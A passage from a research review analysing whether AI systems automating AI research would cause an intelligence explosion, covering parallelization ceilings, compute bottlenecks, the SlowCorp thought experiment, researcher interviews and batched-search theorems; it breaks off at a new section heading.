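Estimating λ from the team's growth from one experiment at a time to ten would give a value of 1. That value predicts that running 10,000 at a time would finish the project in under an hour and a half, but it actually takes 15 days. If the options for a later step can't be listed until the earlier step is settled, λ falls from 1 to 0 at ten experiments at a time. Historical estimates of λ would likewise overstate the gain from adding many more researchers if they come from a period when laboratories could still find separate work for each new one.

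In place of the standard equation's unlimited input, Trammell proposes that effective research input is the smaller of two quantities:

$$\text{effective input} = \min(E, P)$$

E is research labor as before, or research inputs more generally. P is what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the capacity to divide research, carry it out, coordinate it and combine the results. It can be read as the largest amount of research input that current tools can use at once. A simulator that let the factory's engineers test many changes side by side would raise P. Anthropic's agent teams also raise P by letting one project use more compute at a time.

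The serial depth of experiments and the difficulty of coordination both limit P in AI research. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. Trammell expects AI systems to be much better than people at parts of this coordination. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so P might jump when AI takes over the research. Raising P further after the jump is itself a research problem.

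Trammell thinks that laboratories could usually have used more researchers than they had. If so, P was rarely the limit, and past growth rates are weak evidence of how high it is or how quickly it can rise. In both Trammell's model and the standard one, AI research on fixed hardware does not explode if software quality has historically grown more slowly than the research inputs behind it. If software quality has grown faster, the result in Trammell's model depends on P, and there are three cases.

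In the first case, P rises at least as fast as research input, so the ceiling never takes effect and the explosion happens as the standard model predicts.

In the second case, P rises more slowly than research input but faster than ideas get harder to find. Some of the AI researchers are surplus, but the number of useful ones still grows fast enough to accelerate progress, so an explosion still happens but takes longer.

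In the third, P rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. Automation can make progress faster than it is now, but the growth rate then stays constant, no matter how many copies the company can run.

Chan and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how far apart these cases are. With r at about 1.39, effective input has to grow 1.65-fold for each doubling of software quality to keep the growth rate constant, and the number of AI researchers doubles in the same time. The table below uses λ = 0.7 and starts from a 4.5-month doubling time. The second and third rows assume that P is the limit from the first day.

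| Growth of P with each doubling of software quality | Course of progress | Years until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | Explosion as in the standard model | 2.7 |
| 1.8-fold | Slower explosion | 5.7 |
| 1.65-fold | Steady exponential growth | Never |

The outcomes range from no explosion if P grows 1.65-fold to no delay if it grows 2-fold. If P grew less than 1.65-fold, progress would slow down. Nobody has really measured the growth of P, let alone this precisely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and seeing where extra agents stop helping.

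The height of the ceiling matters as well as its growth. If today's tools could make good use of a million times the present research effort, an explosion could go far before P had any effect, even in the third case. If they could use only ten times as much, most of the new workforce would be idle from the start. The three cases describe only where growth ends up, not how much happens before that. Trammell therefore says that limits on parallel work will not necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion.

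An earlier version of the idea, which Ho and Whitfill describe, moves gradually between the two regimes. It combines research input with the current quality of software so that a lot of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Each extra researcher adds a little less than the last, and total effective input approaches a limit that rises as the software improves. This is probably closer to how a real laboratory would run out of useful work, but Ho and Whitfill point out that it makes the model harder to estimate.

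Ord reaches a similar conclusion by considering how long each loop of self-improvement takes. Growth is exponential while humans do the research, then faster than exponential as AI systems shorten the loop. As the loop approaches its minimum length, growth settles toward a new exponential at machine speed. This resembles Trammell's third case, except that the limit is latency alone, so better coordination would not lift it. Ord also attributes the endless growth in the standard models to their simple power laws, under which diminishing returns work the same way at every scale and never stop progress.

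AI systems could speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell mentions that each copy may develop better research taste, meaning judgment about which experiments are worth running, much faster than people do. Trammell's ceiling applies to speedups from a growing workforce, which most existing models rely on.

### Forethought's allowance for parallel labor

The forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats more researchers and faster researchers differently. It begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the calculation of how much this speeds up software progress, the growth rate g depends on the number of researchers N, their thinking speed v and the compute for experiments C:

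$$g \propto \left(N^{\lambda}\,v\right)^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}A^{-\beta}$$

Forethought sets λ at 0.6. It sets the exponent α, the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than from compute, at 0.5. Thirty times as many researchers then make progress 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Researchers who think thirty times as fast avoid the penalty for parallel work, so they make progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Both changes together give a speedup of 15. The same formula gives a speedup of 7.7 if the whole 900-fold increase in labor comes from extra copies, and 30 if it all comes from faster thinking.

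This formula has no separate term for latency. If researchers on the twelve-step project thought thirty times as fast, they would finish only 1.4 times as quickly, because they would still wait 60 days for results. This example somewhat overstates the problem, since faster researchers could also use the time to design shorter experiments or to work out some answers without running any. Forethought's formula allows for that substitution but puts no limit on it, which implies that researchers who thought infinitely fast would make infinitely fast progress on the same chips.

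For its final forecast, Forethought combines the figure of 15 with surveys and other estimates and chooses a median initial speedup of 8, with a range of 2 to 32. Parallel labor then enters the model again, because each improvement in software enlarges the AI workforce. The pace of progress scales with parallel labor raised to the power p = λα, which has a median of 0.3 and a range of 0.15 to 0.6. At 0.3, a thousand times the labor makes progress about eight times as fast.

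Each doubling of software takes a different time from the one before, by a factor of

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

where r is again the returns to research, this time after an allowance for fixed compute. Its median is 1.2. With p at 0.3, the second doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the first. With p at 0.6 it takes 6.7 percent less, and with p at 0.15 only 1.7 percent less. The value of p can change how quickly progress accelerates, but whether it accelerates depends on r, and Forethought calls p the less important parameter.

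That judgment follows partly from how Forethought samples its parameters. The returns r equal λα/β, so λ appears in both p and r, yet the simulations sample them independently. If parallel work turned out to be harder than expected and β stayed the same, both p and r would fall, and the fall in r could turn acceleration into slowdown. Forethought can reply that it estimates r directly from history, whatever the values of λ and β. But that estimate includes large adjustments. It starts at 1.4 from data on computer vision, rises to about 4 to allow for more capable models and improvements after pretraining, and falls to 1.2 to allow for fixed hardware and worsening returns. The history also covers a far smaller increase in researchers than the forecast does.

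On these assumptions, Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that AI improving its own software compresses at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses at least ten. A variant that includes retraining time leads to much the same conclusion.

Progress this fast would limit how long each experiment could take. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. Fitting those into one year means a doubling about every 15 days. Ten years of progress in one year means a doubling every four and a half days. If each doubling took a chain of ten experiments, each waiting for the one before, an experiment could last no more than a day and a half in the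 first case and about eleven hours in the second, with no time for anything else. The number ten is invented, and much of the work on one doubling could overlap with work on the next. Still, the slower forecast seems compatible with small and medium-sized experiments, while the faster one leaves very little time for chains of large ones.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between fields of research and a second loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent the singularity if automation advances quickly enough. According to Trammell, no growth model in use has included a limit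 on parallel work, and such a limit could hold back research even after AI had automated every task.

### When large experiments are the scarce input

Forethought's assumption that thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments is open to testing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can replace one with the other. They combine research compute K and labor L into research effort F:

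$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. Suppose γ is one half, both inputs start at 1, and labor then grows a millionfold while compute stays the same. With σ at 2, research effort grows about 250,000-fold. With σ at 1, Forethought's assumption, it grows a thousandfold. With σ at 0.5, it less than doubles. When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, much as P does in Trammell's model. Whitfill and Wu find that software progress could then explode only if it would also have exploded with a constant number of human researchers, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

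Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated headcount, wages, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. This comparison gave a σ of 2.58, so labor seemed to be a good substitute for compute.

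The second specification replaces compute with the number of experiments that a company can run near the scale of its largest models. This number is

$$x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where K_training is the compute that goes into training the company's models, and x rises if researchers can learn the same things from smaller experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. With this change, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

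The result reverses because compute has become cheaper relative to labor, while near-frontier experiments have become more expensive. Suppose that the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, wages double, and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. Compute is then 20 times cheaper relative to labor, but a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to labor. Companies meanwhile spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. Under the first specification, they are buying more of something that has become cheaper, as one would expect if it can replace labor. Under the second, they are spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that they cannot do without it.

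The second specification models research more believably but relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of the ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and they acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio also looks doubtful because Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a minority of research and development compute.

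The first specification's estimate of σ stayed above 1 when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind's data, where wages are most reliable, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The second specification's estimate stayed near or below zero in every test. The data can't yet settle whether labor can replace large experiments, though the first specification is hard to defend if researchers need experiments that grow with their models.

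Both specifications measure a shortage of compute, but neither includes waiting time. Better extrapolation would reduce both, because small experiments use less compute and need fewer sequential training steps. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed x has no effect on whether an explosion occurs. But if AI researchers became steadily better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, x would rise, and so would the limit that large experiments place on progress.

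## Thought experiments and interviews on faster and more numerous researchers

No AI company has had a research staff that thinks fifty times as fast as people, so past data cannot show how much such a staff would achieve with a fixed stock of chips. The available estimates come from thought experiments about imaginary companies and interviews with AI researchers.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, written mainly by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, compares three companies that have very different staffs but each use the same total amount of computing, 10 million H100-years.

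| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company once AI does all the research, with 200,000 copies that each think fifty times as fast as a person. Greenblatt's factor of fifty includes a factor of three for working around the clock. Each copy gets 50 years of working time in one calendar year. The company still owns 10 million chips, but in an hour of a copy's thinking they do only as much work as 200,000 chips would do in an hour for a human staff.

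The argument's first premise is that SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. The second premise is that if worse labor would slow progress that much, better labor should speed it up by a similar amount, unless human researchers happen to be at a special point where improvement stops helping. It follows that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would nearly keep up with NormalCorp should expect automation to speed up progress only a little.

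Chan and colleagues give a shorter version, arguing that large speedups are plausible because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

### Does a large slowdown imply a large speedup?

Speeding up and slowing down researchers' thinking don't have symmetric effects on a fixed chain of experiments. In the version of the twelve-step project that includes thinking time, the researchers spent 60 days waiting for results and 24 days thinking, for a total of 84. If they thought fifty times more slowly, the thinking would take 1,200 days and the project 1,260, or 15 times as long. If they thought fifty times faster, the project would still take just over 60 days, a speedup of 1.4. Someone who knew only about the slowdown would accept Greenblatt's first premise and then, by assuming symmetry, overestimate the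 speedup more than tenfold.

In a chain like this, the slowdown is always larger than the speedup, unless researchers spend all their time thinking or all of it waiting. If researchers thought fifty times as fast, the project would go ten times as fast only if waiting took up no more than about 8 percent of the original time, and twenty times as fast only if it took up no more than about 3 percent. Faster researchers would probably also design shorter experiments and skip some altogether, so the speedup would be more than 1.4. How much more depends on what they could do with the extra thinking time, which we can't learn from imagining SlowCorp.

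Greenblatt replies to this kind of objection by imagining aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people but have as many chips. Aliens wondering what human speed would do for them are in the same position as people wondering about AutomatedCorp, and they would be wrong to assume that extra speed is useless. Without evidence about where human researchers stand, we should expect the two speedups, from alien to human and from human to AutomatedCorp, to have similar effects. On the twelve-step project, however, human speed would give the aliens a fifteenfold gain, and people would be wrong to expect the same gain from the next speedup. The difference comes from the share of time that researchers already spend waiting, which a company could measure. Greenblatt accepts that experiments could show that the two speedups differ, but doubts that anyone could show it reliably by analysis alone.

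The essay also considers that the two steps might differ because large teams lose more to duplicated work than small ones do. To allow for this, Greenblatt cuts SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but increases AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. The two changes have about the same effect if the parallelization exponent λ is 0.7 for the smaller teams and 0.3 for the larger, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both slightly above 3. An exponent of 0.3 is a generous allowance, because Greenblatt says in the comments that 0.4 is about the harshest penalty anyone has proposed.

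Quality of labor is harder to balance. If a company depends on a few exceptional people, SlowCorp suffers badly from losing them, while AutomatedCorp may gain little from having 200,000 of them. Greenblatt could balance the two companies by making every SlowCorp researcher worse, and every AutomatedCorp researcher better, by the gap between a median researcher and the best few. But some of AutomatedCorp's staff would then be far more capable than any human, which is harder to imagine. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a blog post with almost the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper, offers a little evidence on how much quality matters. It cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best rather than its median. If so, a large part of AutomatedCorp's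 advantage comes from better judgment, which can reduce the number of experiments that have to run one after another even when adding staff cannot.

A company might also have the right balance of labor and compute already. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the water hardly improves it. Greenblatt replies that the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-millionfold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and 2025, and both compute and labor remained useful. Companies also cannot pay to make their employees think faster, so they did not choose today's thinking speed as the best one.

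One commenter on the essay answered that the industry had those 13 years to adapt, whereas SlowCorp flounders because it suddenly has 625,000 chips per researcher and only a week to use them. The commenter argued that a company that had always worked this way would have developed training runs that spread over far more chips and finish in a day, and would have automated much of the tuning. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter could not guess by how much. This weakens the first premise, because some of SlowCorp's imagined failure comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp's staff have plenty of time to adapt.

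### Waiting time and similar copies

The comparison assumes away two of the main obstacles to fast research, one of which is the serial time of training runs. The table appears to let AutomatedCorp train a model for years, though only one calendar year passes. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this advantage and any trouble SlowCorp would have in spreading its runs over more chips. A reply in the comments suggests imagining that SlowCorp's chips run fifty times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp's fifty times slower.

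With that correction, all three companies can run equally long chains of experiments. If each experiment takes NormalCorp nine days, each company can run about 40 in a row. Between one result and the next, SlowCorp's staff have about four hours to think, NormalCorp's have nine days and AutomatedCorp's have 450 days. The question is then how much researchers gain from the extra thinking time. Another commenter described the problem in much the same way and tentatively expected the gains to diminish quickly. This commenter also thought that dividing experiment design among many researchers would be difficult, because it depends on pooling their judgment, which they acquire mostly by running experiments.

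The other obstacle is that copies of one model are similar to each other. Even if each copy matched the best human researcher, together they could find fewer good ideas than a group of different people. Greenblatt assumes that developers have solved this problem. A commenter who expected a tenfold speedup rather than a twentyfold one warned that a thousand parallel research groups might find the same 20 insights fifty times over.

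### Large experiments as the limit

The main dispute in the comments is about Greenblatt's evidence from the growth of compute. The objector argued that the limit may be the number of experiments near the largest scale, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, and that this number did not rise with total compute. If so, the historical growth in compute is not evidence that labor stays useful when the limiting input is fixed. The objector thought that if compute had grown as it did but nobody could run an experiment larger than AlexNet, extra compute would have stopped helping much sooner.

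Greenblatt gave two answers, both with low confidence. First, researchers can probably learn a good deal about larger models from small experiments. Second, AutomatedCorp could plan for a smaller final run of about 10²⁵ FLOP and do many experiments near that size. That run would use roughly a thousandth as much training compute, but algorithmic progress would make up the difference in a little over four years at the normal pace, or about two and a half months at 20 times that pace. At 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, 1 percent of the company's chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

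The objector doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models, tool use or reinforcement learning from human feedback by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, because models that small cannot learn them at all. Another commenter, without inside knowledge, guessed that companies usually test new training methods within a hundredth of the final compute. Greenblatt replied that if small-scale results never carried over, past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to future systems, yet developers still use transformers and other methods from much smaller models. Some methods may carry over from small models while others can be discovered only in large ones.

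*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* adds a historical argument. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the largest scale. If the number of these experiments limited algorithmic progress, progress should have slowed, but it did not. However, the worldwide count may be the wrong measure, because a single company that spends ten times as much on both its largest model and its research can run as many large experiments as before, even while its smaller competitors can no longer run any.

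### Deep and wide projects

One commenter proposed settling the argument with toy dependency graphs. People who picture research as a deep, narrow graph expect almost no speedup from better workers, while those who picture a wide graph with ways around every slow step expect a large one. Greenblatt doubted that toy graphs would add much to studying how parallel AI research is now, or to economists' existing estimates.

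An invented example shows how much a project's length depends on which experiments have to wait for others. The project has 120 experiments. Each takes one researcher ten days to design and then takes five days to run, and there are enough chips to run them all at once. The experiments come in layers, and nobody can start designing a layer until every experiment in the previous one has produced its results. The table gives the project's length in days.

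| Shape of the project | 10 researchers | 500 researchers | 10 researchers, 50 times as fast | 500 researchers, 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 120 | 125 | 15 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 layers of 40 | 135 | 45 | 17.4 | 15.6 |
| 12 layers of 10 | 180 | 180 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| 60 layers of 2 | 900 | 900 | 312 | 312 |

With both improvements, the widest project finishes 24 times as fast, but the two deepest finish only 2.9 times as fast. Adding researchers helps only until every experiment in a layer has its own designer. Faster researchers help in every row, but each layer still takes at least the five days needed to run its experiments.

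Chips also limit the speedup. If the company can run only ten experiments at a time, none of the four projects can take less than 60 days, and the maximum speedup of the widest one falls from 24 to about 2. AutomatedCorp has the same chips as NormalCorp, so it would need smaller or better experiments to exceed this limit.

Greenblatt notes in the comments that even if λ is only 0.4, so that fifty times as many workers are worth a fivefold increase in speed, AutomatedCorp's copies also think fifty times as fast. That answers the worry about crowded teams, but it also means that the forecast relies on faster thinking for most of AutomatedCorp's advantage.

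### Researchers' own estimates

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a similar scenario. In the scenario, each employee has 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, and the company has extra compute to run them. Compute for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated how much faster they would have finished one of their own past projects and how long several years' worth of AI progress would take.

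| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | AI progress in the scenario | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

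Forethought summarizes the answers as speedups of 2 to 20 times. Only one researcher answered 20, and nobody else went above 10. The median speedup is a little over 3 if we take each researcher's answer for the period closest to ten years' worth of progress.

Under Forethought's later growth formula, the same 30 copies and thirtyfold speed would make software progress 15 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and the other half continues at its usual rate, overall progress becomes 8 times as fast, more than double the median answer.

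Most of the five researchers interviewed said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. Forethought reports this under the heading of compute, and the interview questions did not distinguish compute from latency, so it is unclear how much of the problem is latency. One researcher described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, which is a shortage of compute rather than a latency problem.

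The researchers disagreed most about ways to save experiment time. One estimated that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5 percent, while another estimated tenfold. Estimates for eliminating bugs ranged from 5 percent to fivefold. One researcher also doubted that extra copies would help in proportion to their number, because they might create work for one another, such as code review.

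The interviews covered only five people, whom the interviewers knew through their professional networks, so they don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Forethought thinks the participants best represent those who expect fast progress. The interviews are more useful for identifying what the answer depends on, above all how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They also date from 2024, when participants had to imagine automated colleagues. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

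In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted a larger set of interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, from companies, universities and nonprofits. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some participants saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, and others saw it as a possible physical barrier to explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Field and colleagues did not ask for a speedup under fixed conditions, so their results can't narrow Forethought's range. They do not list waiting time among the main constraints.

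In a pilot survey, METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. These figures combine doubts about when AI will automate research and how much that would help. Someone could expect a twentyfold speedup from AutomatedCorp and still give a low probability because they don't expect anything like it to exist by 2029.

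### Research that needs years of thought

In other fields, the longest chain may consist of thinking. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2022 that this is true of alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He was answering researchers who justified work that advanced AI capabilities by saying it advanced alignment even more.

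In Soares's toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four indivisible 25-year pieces, so the job takes at least 25 years however many people work on it. If advanced AI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research.

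Soares counted studies of how existing models behave as work that can be divided among many people, because they can all make observations at once. The serial part is finding the right concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity. He thought that fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, even if every leading scientist takes part.

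Soares also observed that the leading alignment researchers did not speed each other up, and that each newcomer with a strong idea started a separate line of research. Adding lines saves no time if every line takes 30 years, but if their durations vary, the first success comes a little sooner. For example, if each line is equally likely to take any time between 20 and 40 years, the first success takes an average of 30 years with one line, 24 with four and 21 with nineteen.

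Critics replied that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial, while engineering has sped up greatly in wartime when governments added people and money. A defender of the argument answered that alignment was not yet a well-defined engineering problem. Another reply was that alignment may not need a complete theory, because methods good enough for one generation of AI could let that generation help align the next, as long as safety methods stayed ahead of capabilities. Researchers also may not know which questions need long thought until they have done some of the work that can be divided among many people.

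AI copies could also shorten the serial part directly, because they may think faster than people. At AutomatedCorp's speed, 25 years of thought take six months. Faster thinking helps Soares's chain far more than a chain of training runs, but people would have to trust the copies' work on alignment before solving alignment. New copies of a model also all start with the same training, so a generation that sees the subject differently might require a new model. If each model takes three to six months to train, three generations would take 9 to 18 months, however fast the copies think.

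## Mathematical results on how many rounds of testing a search needs

A laboratory that can't wait for every result can run its experiments in rounds and look at the results only when a round ends. Mathematicians have worked out how much a search loses by doing this for several kinds of search. They usually allow a very large number of tests in each round and count how many rounds the search needs. For some problems, five rounds do almost as well as a million. For others, a search that runs a million tests per round needs about as many rounds as one that runs a single test per round.

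Most of these theorems leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The numerical examples do the same, so they show only rough sizes.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Doctors in clinical trials treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked in *Batched Bandit Problems* how many groups a trial needs. In their model, each of T patients receives one of two treatments, and the doctors do not know which works better on average. The trial's regret is the total benefit patients lose by receiving the worse treatment.

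If the doctors can change their plan after every patient, the regret in the worst case is about √T, or 1,000 for a million patients. With M groups, it is about

$$T^{\frac{1}{2-2^{1-M}}}$$

| Groups | Worst-case regret for a million patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Each group has to be much larger than the one before. With three groups, the doctors should look at the results after about 2,700 patients and again after 139,000. After t patients they can detect a difference of roughly 1/√t, so any difference they have missed is smaller than that and does little harm to each later patient. These sizes limit the loss in each group to about 2,700. If the number of patients is squared, the doctors need only about one more group.

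*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to K options, which multiplies the regret by √K. It also proves that no method can do much better, even if it sets each group's size as it goes along.

The worst case is a pair of treatments so similar that doctors can barely tell them apart. When the differences are larger, deciding after every patient brings the regret down to about log T, and it takes more groups to match that. The regret with M groups is then about

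$$\frac{K\,T^{1/M}}{\Delta}$$

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best. For a million patients, T^(1/M) is 1,000 with two groups and 10 with six. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), the penalty for working in groups shrinks to a constant factor once their number reaches a fixed multiple of log T. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

A team that compares fifty values of a training setting faces a similar problem, except that the loss is wasted compute rather than lost benefit. The theorems assume that each option has a fixed average result with independent random noise around it. They also assume that the list of options is complete at the start, so researchers can use results to compare the options but not to add new ones.

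### Combining improvements that overlap

Suppose that a team has n possible changes to a model and wants the best combination of k of them. Let f(S) be the performance with the set of changes S. The function f is submodular if each change helps less, or at least no more, when the team has already made others:

$$f(S\cup\{a\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(T\cup\{a\})-f(T)\quad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T \text{ and } a\notin T$$

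The obvious method tries every remaining change on top of the current model, keeps the best one and repeats, which takes k rounds. If extra changes never hurt, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. No method that uses a polynomial number of tests (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of n) can guarantee more.

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2018), in *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization*, prove that a number of rounds proportional to log n is enough to guarantee

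$$f(S)\ge\left(1-\frac{1}{e}-\varepsilon\right)\text{OPT}$$

with high probability, where OPT is the best possible value and ε is any small constant. Their method adds whole blocks of changes at once. It repeatedly tests how much each change adds to a random block, discards those that add little, and then takes a random block from the survivors. For 1,000 changes chosen from a million, the one-by-one method needs 1,000 rounds, while log n is only about 14, though the constant in front of it depends on ε.

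Diminishing returns make the speedup possible. Any change worth making late in the project is worth at least as much at the start, so an early test can reveal it. Two of the three researchers had already shown that no method can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum in substantially fewer than log n rounds. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li and Liu, 2020) shows that the number of rounds must grow polynomially as the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, so the last few percent still take many rounds.

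The assumption fails in AI research whenever one change makes another more useful. For example, a test of extra training data in NanoChat could have shown no benefit before Ning and colleagues' agents repaired the attention code.

### Functions that reveal one direction at a time

Convex optimization means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, with no higher dips to get stuck in. The searcher picks a point and learns the function's height and slope there. Gradient descent does this repeatedly, stepping downhill each time. If the function may have sharp creases, the method needs about 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the minimum, so halving the error takes four times as many steps.

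Testing many points at once barely helps over a wide range. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, consider functions of d variables whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit, with all test points inside a ball of radius 1. They prove that for any method making polynomially many tests in each of N rounds, some such function leaves an error of at least

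$$f(x)-f^{*}\ge\frac{1}{4\sqrt{N}}\qquad\text{for } N \text{ up to about } \sqrt{\frac{d}{\log^{3} d}}$$

with high probability, where f* is the minimum. Gradient descent with one test per round already achieves an error of about 1/√N, so the extra tests can improve the result by no more than a constant factor.

The proof builds on a function that Arkadi Nemirovski used in 1994:

$$\max_{i}\left(v_i\cdot x-i\gamma\right)$$

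Here the v_i are hidden directions, all perpendicular to one another, and γ is a small positive number. In a space with many dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it. The penalty iγ is larger for later directions, so until the searcher has found direction 5, it learns nothing about direction 6 from its tests. Even polynomially many guesses are too few to hit a later direction by luck. This resembles a research project in which nobody can list the options for the next step until the current one is finished.

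Nemirovski's construction proves the limit for up to about d^(1/3) rounds, where d is the number of variables, or 100 rounds for a million variables. Balkanski and Singer independently found a similar construction in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018). Bubeck and colleagues extend the limit to about √d rounds, or 1,000 for a million variables, by adding a second function that hides the directions from most tests. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) proves similar limits for smoother functions and other ways of measuring distance.

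Beyond √d rounds, testing in parallel helps. With a million variables (d) and a target error (ε) of 0.0001, the best method with one test per round needs at least a million rounds. Bubeck and colleagues' parallel method needs about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds, or 46,000, but it makes about 10¹⁴ tests in each round.

Balkanski and Singer also list exceptions. If the function is a sum of many parts, such as a model's total error over many pieces of text, the searcher can work on the parts in parallel. Functions of only a few variables also allow a speedup if the searcher can run a number of tests exponential in the number of variables.

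The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, whose error is not a convex function of their weights. It also assumes the hardest possible function to search and a searcher who knows nothing else about it, whereas researchers usually have some idea of where to look next.

### Searching a grid for a good combination

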